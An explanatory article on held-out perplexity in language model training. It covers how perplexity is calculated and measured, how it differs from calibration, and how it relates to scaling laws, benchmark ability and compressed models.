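# Held-out perplexity in language model training, and what it does not say about calibration or safety

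## What are held-out perplexity and calibration?

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to everything that might come next. Held-out perplexity measures how well the model predicts text it was not trained on, with lower scores meaning better predictions. Developers use it to compare models and guide their training. Probabilities are well calibrated if they match how often the predicted events happen. For example, a weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain.

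Held-out perplexity and calibration are easy to confuse because both compare predicted probabilities with what actually happened. For a long time, only researchers had much reason to care about the difference. That changed when OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposed perplexity as a common measure for AI developers and as part of the basis for shared safety limits.

### Tokens, training and held-out text

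Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Language Models* (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023), a primer for non-specialists, describes the usual way of building that vocabulary. It starts with individual characters. A program then repeatedly finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a large body of text and adds the pair as a new piece, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several. If a language rarely appears in that text, its words are split into many short tokens, which affects how well the model handles the language.

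Given some preceding text (the context), the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. These probabilities, called the next-token distribution, add up to 1, and in practice none is ever exactly 0. To write text, a program picks one token from the distribution, either the most likely one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again. Perplexity is calculated directly from the distribution, so it does not depend on how a program picks tokens.

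The probabilities come from pretraining. A model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Pretraining goes through an enormous amount of text, compares the model's distribution at each position with the token that came next, and shifts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer at each position is the next token. The result is a base model, which continues text and has had no other training. Chat products need a further stage, post-training, which includes instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. Instruction tuning trains the model on instructions paired with the desired responses. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model towards outputs that score well, such as those that human judges preferred. In OpenAI's simplified picture, pretraining creates a model's capabilities and the later techniques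 elicit them, though the distinction between the phases can be unclear.

A model can do well on its training text by memorising it, so developers keep a held-out set of text that they exclude from training and use only for measurement. Serrano and colleagues compare testing a model on text it was trained on to giving a student a copy of the final exam a few weeks early. Even if the student behaved honourably, a high mark would no longer show that they had learned the material.

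Older papers use the phrase a little differently. *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* (Goodman, 2001) split a collection of business news into three non-overlapping parts: one for training, a "heldout" part for tuning the models' settings, and a test part for the final scores. Separating tuning from testing guards against a subtler form of the exam problem, because settings chosen for doing well on a particular text make the model look better on that text than it would on others. OpenAI uses "held-out dataset" to mean the one on which it tracks progress.

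### Log loss and perplexity

Suppose the context is "The dog ate" and the held-out text continues with the four tokens "the", "rest", "of" and "dinner". The model predicts each token from the real text before it, and assigns these four probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The product of these probabilities, 0.01, is the probability of the whole continuation.

Products like this shrink very fast, and over thousands of tokens they become too small for a computer to handle comfortably. Logarithms turn the product into a sum. The log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually came next. For a text of N tokens, w₁ to w_N, it is

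$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

and the perplexity is its exponential:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

In the example the four terms are 0.693, 1.386, 0.223 and 2.303. They sum to 4.605, so the log loss is 1.151 and the perplexity is 3.16. Goodman's equivalent method is to multiply the inverses of the probabilities (2, 4, 1.25 and 10), which gives 100, and take the fourth root.

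Other names for log loss include cross-entropy loss, pretraining loss and log-perplexity. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural and in bits when it is base 2. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so a loss of 1.151 nats is 1.661 bits. The perplexity is the same in either unit, because e to the power 1.151 and 2 to the power 1.661 are both about 3.16.

The loss, measured in bits, is the average number of binary digits per token that an ideal coding scheme would need to store the text using the model's predictions. This is why OpenAI can describe pretraining as training a "compressor". Dividing the total bits by the number of bytes in the text, rather than the number of tokens, gives bits per byte, which can be compared across models with different vocabularies.

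It helps to know whether a figure is perplexity or its logarithm. OpenAI reports a log-perplexity of about 0.91 for GPT-4 on its internal code, which is a perplexity of about 2.5 if the logarithm is natural. The same progress also looks different on the two scales. A 20% fall in perplexity is a fall of 0.32 bits in log-perplexity, and Goodman suspected that researchers usually quote the percentage because it sounds much better.

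Perplexity can be read as an effective number of equally likely choices. A model that spread its probability evenly over 100 words would have a perplexity of exactly 100, whatever the text. The model in the example, with a perplexity of 3.16, was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among slightly more than three equally likely tokens. Serrano and colleagues call this the average "branch factor".

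Perplexity averages over easy and hard positions on a logarithmic scale, so it does not show how often a model's best guess is right. One model of the Brown Corpus, a standard collection of American English, had a perplexity of 247 per word. That does not mean a best guess at the next word would be right only once in 247 tries, since always guessing "the" would be right about 7% of the time.

The logarithm also means that one badly predicted token can raise perplexity sharply. "Dinner", with its probability of 0.1, accounts for half the total loss in the example. If the model had given it 0.0001, the perplexity would have been 17.8 instead of 3.16, and a probability of 0 would have made it infinite. The gain from raising a token's probability depends only on the ratio of the new value to the old, so raising "dinner" from 0.1 to 0.2 improves the score exactly as much as raising "rest" from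 0.25 to 0.5. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, for a model that gave every token a probability of 1. Fresh text always contains some real uncertainty, so no model can reach 1 on text it hasn't seen, and Serrano and colleagues advise checking whether the test text leaked into training when the value is very close to 1.

Frederick Jelinek and colleagues introduced perplexity in 1977 to measure the difficulty of a speech recognition task. A recogniser may be unable to tell "peach" from "teach" by sound, but after "He ate the" a language model can favour "peach" (Ueberla, 1994, *Analyzing and Improving Statistical Language Models for Speech Recognition*). Perplexity let researchers judge the language model without running the whole recogniser, and this mostly worked, though some early models with much lower perplexity made recognition no better or even worse. Clarkson and Robinson (1999),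 in *Towards Improved Language Model Evaluation Measures*, built two models with an identical perplexity of 134.4 and got word error rates of 37.9% with one and 39.3% with the other. They traced the difference to how a model spreads the remaining probability over the wrong words, which perplexity doesn't measure but which matters because those words compete with the right one inside the recogniser. Still, across 50 models they found a correlation of 0.955 between perplexity and error rate.

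### Calibration, ECE and the Brier score

Calibration is agreement between stated probability and observed frequency. In symbols, a model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value of p,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

A single prediction cannot be well or badly calibrated in this sense. If a model gives an answer an 80% chance of being right and the answer is wrong, the model may still be well calibrated, because about 20% of such answers should be wrong. Measuring calibration requires comparing the predicted probabilities with how often the answers are right over many predictions.

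For example, a model might answer 100 yes-or-no questions and give a probability that each answer is right. This example uses only three levels of confidence to keep the arithmetic short.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 0 |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0.10 |
| 95% | 20 | 18 | 90% | 0.05 |

A reliability diagram plots such a table, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. If a model is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Here the 60% group lies on the diagonal and the other two fall below it, which means the model is overconfident in those two groups. Points above the diagonal would mean the model was right more often than its probabilities implied.

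Expected calibration error, or ECE, boils the diagram down to one number. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each group weighted by its share of the predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

where n_b is the number of predictions in group b. For the table this is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.04. On average, then, confidence and accuracy lie four percentage points apart. With real models the confidences take all sorts of values, and whoever does the measuring has to sort them into groups, a choice that can itself move the result.

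A model can have a low ECE without being informative. The model in the table got 69 out of 100 answers right. If it had given the same answers but assigned each one a 69% probability of being correct, its ECE would be zero, but those probabilities would not help distinguish reliable answers from doubtful ones.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, picks this up. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome y counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong:

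$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and assigning 50% every time gives 0.25. The model in the table scores 0.205, while the version that assigns 69% to everything scores 0.214. The model in the table is slightly overconfident, but it has the better Brier score because its probabilities separate better answers from worse ones. The uninformative version has the better ECE.

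Log loss can also be used for yes-or-no questions, with the probability of the true outcome replacing the probability of the next token. It ranks the two models in the same order as the Brier score, with losses of 0.597 and 0.619 nats. The two measures differ most in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. The Brier score for a single answer is at most 1, but log loss has no upper limit. A wrong answer given at 95% confidence has a log loss of 3.0 nats, one at 99% has a loss of 4.6, and the loss keeps rising as confidence approaches certainty.

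### Next tokens, answers and stated confidence

The statement "the model is well calibrated" is incomplete until we know which probabilities it refers to. For language models, there are at least three possibilities.

One kind of calibration concerns the probability of the next token. To check it, we collect the cases in a body of text where the model gave some token a probability of about 30%, and see whether that token came next in about 30% of them. This check compares the model's probabilities with the text, regardless of what the text contains.

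Another is the probability that an answer is correct, which is judged against the truth. For a yes-or-no question, researchers can get this probability from the next-token distribution by comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Open questions are harder because the same answer can be worded in several ways, such as "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra", and the probability of any one wording understates the probability of the answer. Researchers can add up the probabilities of the different wordings, or have the model answer many times and count how often the answers agree.

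Even a perfect next-token predictor could do badly on correctness. Serrano and colleagues point out that training text may repeat a false claim, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism, often enough for a model to learn it as a pattern. If 30% of the sentences that open a certain way on some kind of web page end in such a falsehood, a calibrated next-token distribution for those pages puts 30% on the false ending, which gives the best possible log loss. But 30% is far too high as the probability that the claim is true.

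A model can also state its confidence in words, as in "I'm 90% sure". People who use a chatbot generally see only this kind of confidence. One can check it by collecting the answers that came with "90% sure" and counting how many were right. The model generates the phrase as tokens, like the rest of its text, and the stated percentage need not match the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. For example, a model can assign "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and then write that it is 95% certain.

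Held-out perplexity measures only how well a model predicts the next token. A held-out set may well contain questions with their answers, and people saying how sure they are, but these count only as text to predict. If someone writes that they are 90% sure of something false, a model scores better on that token by giving "90" a higher probability.

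## How is perplexity measured during training, and when can two readings be compared?

The formula for perplexity leaves open which text to hold out, how to cut it into pieces, and when during training to take the reading. Each choice can change the number, sometimes by more than a real improvement in the model would.

### Taking a reading

In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) describe a typical procedure. They tested whether a language model learns better if it also imitates another model's predictions. They trained 24 models, in four sizes from 0.7 to 8 billion parameters, on FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages. They kept 1 billion tokens of it out of all training.

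Held-out text can still appear in the training data, because the same text can appear on several web pages. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) found that 4.6% of the held-out examples in C4, a widely used web collection, had a near-copy in the training part. In a collection of news articles the share was 14.4%. A model that has memorised the copy scores better than it would on unseen text, and *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark for measuring perplexity, reports an effect of several points on the affected documents. Developers therefore remove training passages that also occur in the held-out text, which they call decontamination. *Nested Byte-Level Vocabularies Are Cheap to Deploy and Expensive to Share* (2026) removed every training document that shared any run of 64 bytes, about ten English words, with the held-out text, 6,473 documents in total. This kind of rule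 misses paraphrases and translations.

Next, Lu and Liu join the held-out text into one long sequence of tokens and cut it at random into chunks of 8,192 tokens, the most their models can take in at once (their context length). The model processes each chunk in a single pass and predicts every token from the real text before it, even where its best guess would have been wrong. Lu and Liu then calculate one perplexity for the whole set. The 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 16.8 after training on 10 billion tokens, 12.1 after 50 billion and 10.2 after 300 billion.

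To plot perplexity over time, developers repeat the measurement on checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Because scoring a billion tokens every time would be slow, many use a smaller sample during training. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) reports a light check every 5,000 training steps and a separate, more thorough evaluation.

### What developers do with the curve

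When a model trains on the same text many times, its loss on that text keeps falling, while its loss on the held-out text levels off and then rises. Only the held-out curve reveals this overfitting, which matters most when data are scarce. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) selected the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss from the main part of each run and finished the training from there.

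Held-out loss also helps developers choose between designs. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, tested five published improvements on a small model in 16 combinations, training each combination twice. A "mixture of experts", which sends each token through only a few of many small sub-networks, lowered the loss most, by 0.098 nats on average, but it also roughly tripled the total number of parameters. A gate on the model's attention layers lowered the loss by 0.019 nats when added alone but made almost no difference on average across the combinations. A developer who had tested the gate only by itself would probably have kept it. Sengupta used the same held-out text for tuning and for the final comparison, a shortcut that Goodman's three-way split was meant to avoid.

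Developers choose training data in a similar way. They train a small model on each candidate mixture and hope that the mixtures will rank the same for a large model. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, checked this with models trained on 25 different collections of text, scoring each model by its loss on the correct answers to 30 benchmarks. In about 84% of pairs, the two 150-million-parameter models ranked in the same order as the corresponding 1-billion-parameter models.

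The curve also shows when further training improves the model too little to be worthwhile, and when something has gone wrong, though a brief rise in perplexity isn't always a failure. Baroian and Notebomer (2025), in *Crown, Frame, Reverse*, saw perplexity jump and quickly recover in several of their small models. In one model the jump came just before the end of the run, and it finished at 5.21, while three similar designs finished between 5.06 and 5.09. They sensibly declined to call that design worse.

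A very low loss can also be the result of a bug. While developing the software for the comparison, Sengupta got such a loss because one routine let the model use information from the token it was supposed to predict. Tests on smaller versions of the model had missed the bug.

### Tokenizers and bits per byte

Perplexity is an average per token, and the size of a token depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict because each contains more text, but there are fewer of them. Two models with different tokenizers can therefore have different perplexities even if they predict the text equally well.

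The usual remedy is bits per byte, since a text has the same number of bytes (one for each letter in ordinary English) under every tokenizer. If L is the log loss in nats per token, then

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{L}{\ln 2}\times\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{\text{number of bytes}}$$

When two models' tokens differ in average length, the model with the lower perplexity can be worse at predicting the text. Suppose model A has a loss of 2.0 nats per token and its tokens average 4.5 bytes, while model B has a loss of 1.9 nats per token and its tokens average 4.0 bytes. Their perplexities are 7.4 and 6.7. On a text of a million bytes, A makes about 222,000 predictions with a total loss of 444,000 nats, or 641,000 bits, which is 0.641 bits per byte. B makes 250,000 predictions with a total loss of 475,000 nats, or 685,000 bits, which is 0.685 bits per byte.

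Both models have to score the same text for their perplexities to be comparable. If an evaluation takes a fixed number of tokens from each document collection, a model whose tokenizer has longer tokens is scored on more text. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* had this problem in its main evaluation and added another on text common to all models.

Bits per byte can also be used to compare models that have tokenizers with models that predict one byte at a time. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, found that byte-level models scored better than models with tokenizers when both had the same number of parameters, but worse when both were trained with the same amount of computation. Even with a shared unit, which kind of model is better depends on whether parameters or computation are held equal.

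Bits per byte depends on the tokenizer, although many papers call it "tokenizer-agnostic". *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows this using models that have learned nothing and spread their probability evenly over the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of V tokens, such a model has a loss of log₂ V bits per token, so its bits per byte is log₂ V times the number of tokens per byte. A larger vocabulary raises log₂ V and lowers the number of tokens per byte, but the two changes do not cancel out. On English web text, bits per byte was lowest with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. Two published tokenizers with 200,000 tokens each differed by 0.88 bits per byte before any training, which is more than either model's score in the example above.

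The reason is that developers build vocabularies from real text. Common strings are already single tokens, so even a uniform distribution over tokens favours ordinary text over gibberish. Schaeffer and Koyejo also prove that a measure that removes this head start can't both give its best score only to the true probabilities and give the same score to any two models that assign the same probability to every text. Bits per byte does both, so it doesn't remove the head start. It correctly shows which combination of tokenizer and model predicts a text better, but not how much of the difference is due to the model.

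### Context length, domain and formatting

The first tokens of a chunk are hard to predict because the model has little or no preceding text to use. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a 4,500-token document and a model with a context length of 2,048. The document becomes three chunks, so the model starts without preceding text three times. A model with a context long enough for the whole document would do so only once and get a lower perplexity, even if it made no use of distant text.

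A sliding window reduces the problem. The window moves forward by less than its own length, and only the tokens new to it count towards the score, so nearly all of them have plenty of text before them. *General-purpose, long-context autoregressive modeling with Perceiver AR* (2022) compares models with contexts of 1,024 and 16,384 tokens on a collection of books. The long-context model's perplexity was 0.8 points lower when the window moved 1,024 tokens at a time, but only 0.26 points lower when it moved 16 at a time, so about two-thirds of its apparent advantage came from the way perplexity was measured. Such small steps take much more computation, since the short-context model needs 64 passes where one would otherwise do. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) proposes a compromise in which the window moves by a quarter of its length.

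The choice of text matters at least as much. Lu and Liu's largest model, trained on 300 billion tokens, had a perplexity of 6.8 on held-out FineWeb-Edu but averaged 10.1 on 11 other collections, which included news, court cases, mathematics and computer code. Going from 100 to 300 billion training tokens lowered perplexity by 16% on FineWeb-Edu but by only 5% on the other collections. Baroian and Notebomer were surprised to get perplexities near 5 from models with only 180 million parameters, when the papers they had read reported 10 to 15 for much larger ones. They suspected that their held-out text was too similar to their training text, but did not test this. Outsiders cannot compare their own models' scores with the loss that OpenAI reports on its internal code, because those scores come from different text.

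Formatting has a smaller but similar effect. Lu and Liu join some documents with blank lines and, in question-and-answer collections, put each question together with its answer. Other researchers might add labels. Suppose each question takes 20 tokens, with an average loss of 2.0 nats per token. If every question starts with the same five-token label, the model soon predicts the label almost perfectly, and the average falls to 1.6 nats. The perplexity drops from 7.4 to 5.0, although the model is no better at predicting the questions. Bits per byte would also fall, because the label adds bytes but almost no loss.

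### The learning-rate schedule

Comparing two readings from the same model on the same text can still mislead if they come from different points in the training schedule. The learning rate sets how far each training step shifts the parameters. Developers usually lower it towards the end of a run, which is called decay, and the loss then falls much faster. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) explains this by comparing training to moving through a river valley. With a high learning rate, the model moves quickly downstream but keeps bouncing between the slopes. Decay lets it settle to the bottom, so part of the sudden improvement is earlier progress that was not yet visible in the loss.

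With the common cosine schedule, the learning rate falls gradually over much of the run, so at each intermediate checkpoint it has partly decayed, by an amount that depends on the planned length of the run. A checkpoint at 100 billion tokens from a run planned for 300 billion will look worse than the end of a run planned for 100 billion. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a set of Japanese and English models trained at a constant learning rate until a short decay at the end, to avoid this problem. Checkpoints from the constant part can be compared with one another.

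Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, tested models with 47 million to 1.7 billion parameters and found that decay lowered the loss more in larger models, in longer runs and at higher learning rates. Some researchers had argued that the reduction is roughly constant, which would let developers skip decay in test runs. But before decay, the lowest learning rate tried always looked best, while afterwards the best one was up to four times higher. Anyone who had compared the settings before decay would have picked the wrong one.

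### Noise between runs and checkpoints

Two training runs with identical settings end at slightly different losses, because each starts from random parameters and goes through the text in a random order. Researchers measure this variation by repeating a run with different random seeds, the numbers that control the randomness. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that changing only the starting parameters caused nearly as much variation as changing both the starting parameters and the text order.

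| Source | Parameters | Training tokens | Standard deviation of final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ajroldi and colleagues | 50 million | 6 billion | 0.0027 nats |
| Sengupta | 51 million or more | 300 million | 0.0036 nats |
| *Pre-training under infinite compute* | 300 million | 200 million | 0.0082 nats |
| Baroian and Notebomer | 180 million | 5 billion | 0.011 nats |

A difference of 0.01 nats is about 1% of perplexity, so the standard deviations range from roughly 0.3% to 1.1%. If there is enough held-out text, the choice of text contributes very little of this variation. Ajroldi and colleagues used 838 million tokens and estimated its contribution at 0.0006 nats. They also found that the variation between seeds was up to three times larger with higher learning rates or smaller batches. All of these models are tiny by current standards, and repeating a very large run to measure its noise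 would be too expensive.

*Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) treats a difference as real if it is at least about twice the standard deviation of the difference between two runs that differ only in their seed. That standard deviation is √2 times the one for a single run, so Sengupta's figure of 0.0036 gives a threshold of about 0.01 nats. Averaging over many runs lowers the threshold. With Sengupta's 32 runs it was about 0.004 nats, which is still larger than the attention gate's average effect of 0.002.

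Scores also fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next within a run. Heineman and colleagues trained 20 one-billion-parameter models, varying only the starting parameters or the order of the data. Benchmarks that varied a lot between these runs also varied a lot between the last checkpoints of a single run, so developers can estimate the noise from one run without training more models.

The team then compared this noise with the gap between the best and worst of the 25 models trained on different text. For bits per byte on the correct answers, averaged over 30 benchmarks, the standard deviation between checkpoints was about a thirtieth of the gap. For accuracy and similar scores, it was about a tenth. At almost any point in training, averaging neighbouring checkpoints gave a better forecast of which of two unfinished runs would end up ahead.

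### The unknown floor

Some of the loss on new text comes from real uncertainty that even a perfect model could not remove, and nobody knows how much. Researchers estimate this part by training many models and fitting a formula to their losses, most often

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. As both grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero and only E, the floor, remains.

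Ajroldi and colleagues fitted this formula to their models and got a floor of 1.42 nats. They then tried a newer formula, in which the benefit of more data depends on model size, and got 1.03. The newer formula predicted the losses of 1.7-billion-parameter models left out of the fit about three times as accurately. That is a reason to prefer it for models of about that size, but the floor is the predicted loss for unlimited model size and data, far beyond anything they trained. By the newer formula, halving the distance to the floor with the same methods would take almost 4,000 times as much computation, so they could not train until the curve went flat. Both floors also apply only to their tokenizer and held-out text.

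A model with a loss of 2.0 nats on that text could lower its loss by at most 0.58 nats according to one estimate and 0.97 according to the other. A drop to 1.9 would be 17% of the possible improvement by the first estimate and 10% by the second.

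## What does falling perplexity say about a model's abilities?

Developers work to lower perplexity because they expect a model that predicts text better to also be better at tasks such as answering questions and writing programs. This is a reasonable expectation, because predicting the last line of a worked calculation, or the name that completes a sentence about a battle, takes some of the skill or knowledge that went into writing it. But many tokens take little of either to predict, and perplexity averages over all tokens, so a lower value doesn't show which predictions improved.

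Researchers test the connection between perplexity and ability by comparing a model's loss with its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers. The connection is close among models trained on the same data, but weaker when the training data differ or when developers have compressed or further trained the models.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters and the amount of text it trains on. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues showed that language models' loss falls predictably as model size and training text grow over many orders of magnitude. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues popularised the formula with a floor and two shrinking terms, which Ajroldi and colleagues later fitted to their own models.

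Kaplan's team held that as computing power grows, parameters should increase much faster than text, which led developers to train many early models on too little text. Hoffmann's team found instead that the two should grow at the same rate, with roughly 20 tokens of text per parameter. Later work traced the disagreement to choices that mostly affect small models, such as how to count parameters.

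Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found scaling laws in models with as few as 4 million parameters, but only after trying many training settings at each size. With 4 or 16 settings they saw no law, and they needed 256 for an accurate one. An irregular loss curve for small models may therefore reflect poor tuning.

Scaling laws predict only the loss. To find out what a model with a given loss can do, researchers have to test it.

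### One curve for many training runs

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) did this in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, which studies what developers can do when they run out of fresh text. They can train on the same text several times, or have another model paraphrase it. The team trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on samples of 30 million to 30 billion tokens from Dolma-3, a large public text collection, and added up to 120 billion tokens of repeated or paraphrased text. A small chat model wrote the paraphrases, for example by turning a document into a table or a list of frequently asked questions. The team measured every model's loss on the same 5 million held-out documents.

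They then compared bits per byte on the held-out text with two kinds of benchmark result. On hard benchmarks such as GSM8K (school mathematics), TriviaQA (general knowledge) and HumanEval (programming), models this small do little better than chance. For these, the team measured how well each model predicted the correct answer, again in bits per byte. For five easier benchmarks they used accuracy:

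- LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a passage
- HellaSwag, where it picks the most sensible continuation
- OpenBookQA, with science questions
- RACE and SQuAD, which test reading comprehension

In both comparisons, the runs fell on a single curve. Models with the same bits per byte on held-out text had about the same benchmark results, whatever their size and whether their extra text was repeated or paraphrased. This also held for each benchmark separately.

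Qin and colleagues conclude that held-out loss is enough to predict ability and that knowing how a model was trained adds nothing. Their data support this for the narrow range they tested. All the training text came from one collection, a paraphrase contains mostly the same facts as the original, and the largest model was very small by current standards. The results on the hard benchmarks are also less surprising than those on the easy ones, because predicting a correct answer is a form of text prediction.

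### Choosing training data with small models

Developers choosing between text collections cannot compare losses if each model's held-out text comes from its own collection. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, ranked collections by benchmark results instead. They trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 collections, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. They tested the models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks and measured how often the better of two collections for a small model was also the better one for the largest.

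Rankings based on models of 150 million parameters were correct for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Eight methods that extrapolated from several model sizes did no better for the same amount of computation. Some benchmarks were much more predictable than others. Experiments with 100,000 times less computation than the final models gave useful rankings for ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, but almost nothing short of training the full-sized models did so for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

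On hard benchmarks, small models get so few answers right that their accuracy is mostly noise. Magnusson and colleagues therefore also ranked the small models by the average probability they gave to the correct answer. On two programming benchmarks, this raised the share of correct choices about which collection would produce the better model from near chance to about 80%, even though none of the small models could program yet. This is evidence that prediction and ability are linked, but the models were predicting correct benchmark answers. Perplexity on general text might not have ranked the collections as well.

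### Tasks that do not follow the loss

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined published results on 46 tasks to check whether scores on each task followed a simple formula based on the loss. Such a formula would let a developer predict a large model's score from results on small models. Scores followed one on only 18 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped about, showed no trend, or stayed flat before rising suddenly.

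A lower loss can help on more than 39% of tasks, because a score that rises suddenly has still improved, even if developers could not have predicted it. Some tasks may also look irregular because of how researchers tested them. BoolQ scores showed no trend in one set of models with fairly similar losses, but did in another set with a wider range of losses. CommonsenseQA scores rose smoothly in one set of models and went up and down in the other. The two research teams had used different numbers of answer options, among other differences.

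The choice of evaluation text also mattered. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on C4, the web collection, with models trained on RedPajama, another large collection. At any given loss on C4 text, both groups had the same HellaSwag scores. At a given loss on program code, the C4 models seemed to do much better. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, the RedPajama models looked better when loss was measured on C4 text, while the C4 models looked better when it was measured on code.

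Both comparisons used the same models and benchmark scores, and differed only in the text used to measure loss. RedPajama contains much more code than C4, which probably explains the different results. Training on code lowers a model's loss on code, but may do little for its ability to pick a sensible ending to a story.

### Probability on the wrong options

Part of the irregularity comes from how multiple-choice tests are scored. A program usually takes the probability that the model gives to each option as a continuation of the question, and counts the question as right if the correct option is the most probable. The score therefore depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one, while the loss on the correct answer depends only on the right one.

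For example, suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia, and we test two checkpoints of the same model.

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Canberra" | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Probability of "Sydney" | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Probability of "Melbourne" | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Probability of "Perth" | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Loss on "Canberra" | 3.91 nats | 3.22 nats |
| Canberra's share of the four options | 40% | 33% |
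| Result | Right | Wrong |

The rest of the probability goes to other continuations, such as "The capital is". Between the two checkpoints, the model gets better at predicting that an Australian city's name comes next. This doubles the probability of "Canberra", so the loss on the correct answer falls by 0.69 nats. But the probability of "Sydney" rises fivefold, and the model now gets the question wrong.

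Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, tested five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and calculated how closely the results on each question followed the computation used in training. On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with computation for about 90% of the questions. When they divided the probability of the correct answer by the total probability of all the options, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high. Scoring the answers as right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

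Researchers sometimes replace accuracy with the Brier score because it changes gradually where accuracy jumps. This does not solve the problem, because the Brier score uses the same shares. In the example, the score also worsens, from 0.48 to 0.65 when summed over the four options.

Averaging over many questions does not remove the effect either. If probability moves from one wrong option to another, accuracy changes only when one of them is nearly as probable as the correct answer. Two models with the same average loss can differ in how often this happens. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together. But among questions where the correct answer had the same probability, the probability of the wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude. They suggest that forecasters would have to predict the probability of each wrong option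 on each question separately, and they don't know whether this is feasible.

The same mechanism may explain another result from Magnusson and colleagues. On several benchmarks, the probability of the correct answer was the best guide when the test models were very small. As the test models approached full size, accuracy and other measures that take account of the wrong options became better guides. Perhaps models first learn a benchmark's subject and vocabulary, which makes every option more probable, and only later learn to tell the options apart.

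Clarkson and Robinson's speech recognisers had a similar problem with competing words.

### Compressed models

Engineers often compress a model so that it takes less memory and computation to run. Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits, and pruning sets many parameters to zero. Perplexity is a popular way to check the compressed model because it needs no test questions or answers. In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested how well this check works for financial tasks by compressing Llama-3.1-8B, a chat model with 8 billion parameters, in six ways. The first four compressed versions in the table use quantization, and the last two use pruning.

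| Version | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average classification score | Average numerical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 7.22 | 65.4 | 62.7 |
| SmoothQuant | 7.33 | 65.6 | 61.9 |
| GPTQ | 7.49 | 64.7 | 57.2 |
| AWQ | 7.62 | 64.1 | 61.0 |
| RTN | 7.96 | 61.7 | 57.6 |
| SparseGPT | 9.57 | 51.8 | 44.4 |
| Wanda | 18.17 | 46.5 | 21.9 |

Ranking the six methods by perplexity gave the same order as ranking them by performance on the classification tasks, which include judging whether a sentence about a company is positive or negative. The rankings differed on the numerical tasks, most of which require the model to find figures in a report and calculate with them. GPTQ had a better perplexity than AWQ but did worse on all four numerical benchmarks. On one of them, FinQA, GPTQ scored 36.9 and AWQ scored 45.8. GPTQ also scored slightly below RTN there, even though RTN simply rounds every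 parameter.

Perplexity misranked only GPTQ, and it correctly showed that pruning did far more damage than quantization. But an engineer who used perplexity to choose between GPTQ and AWQ for financial calculations would have picked the wrong one.

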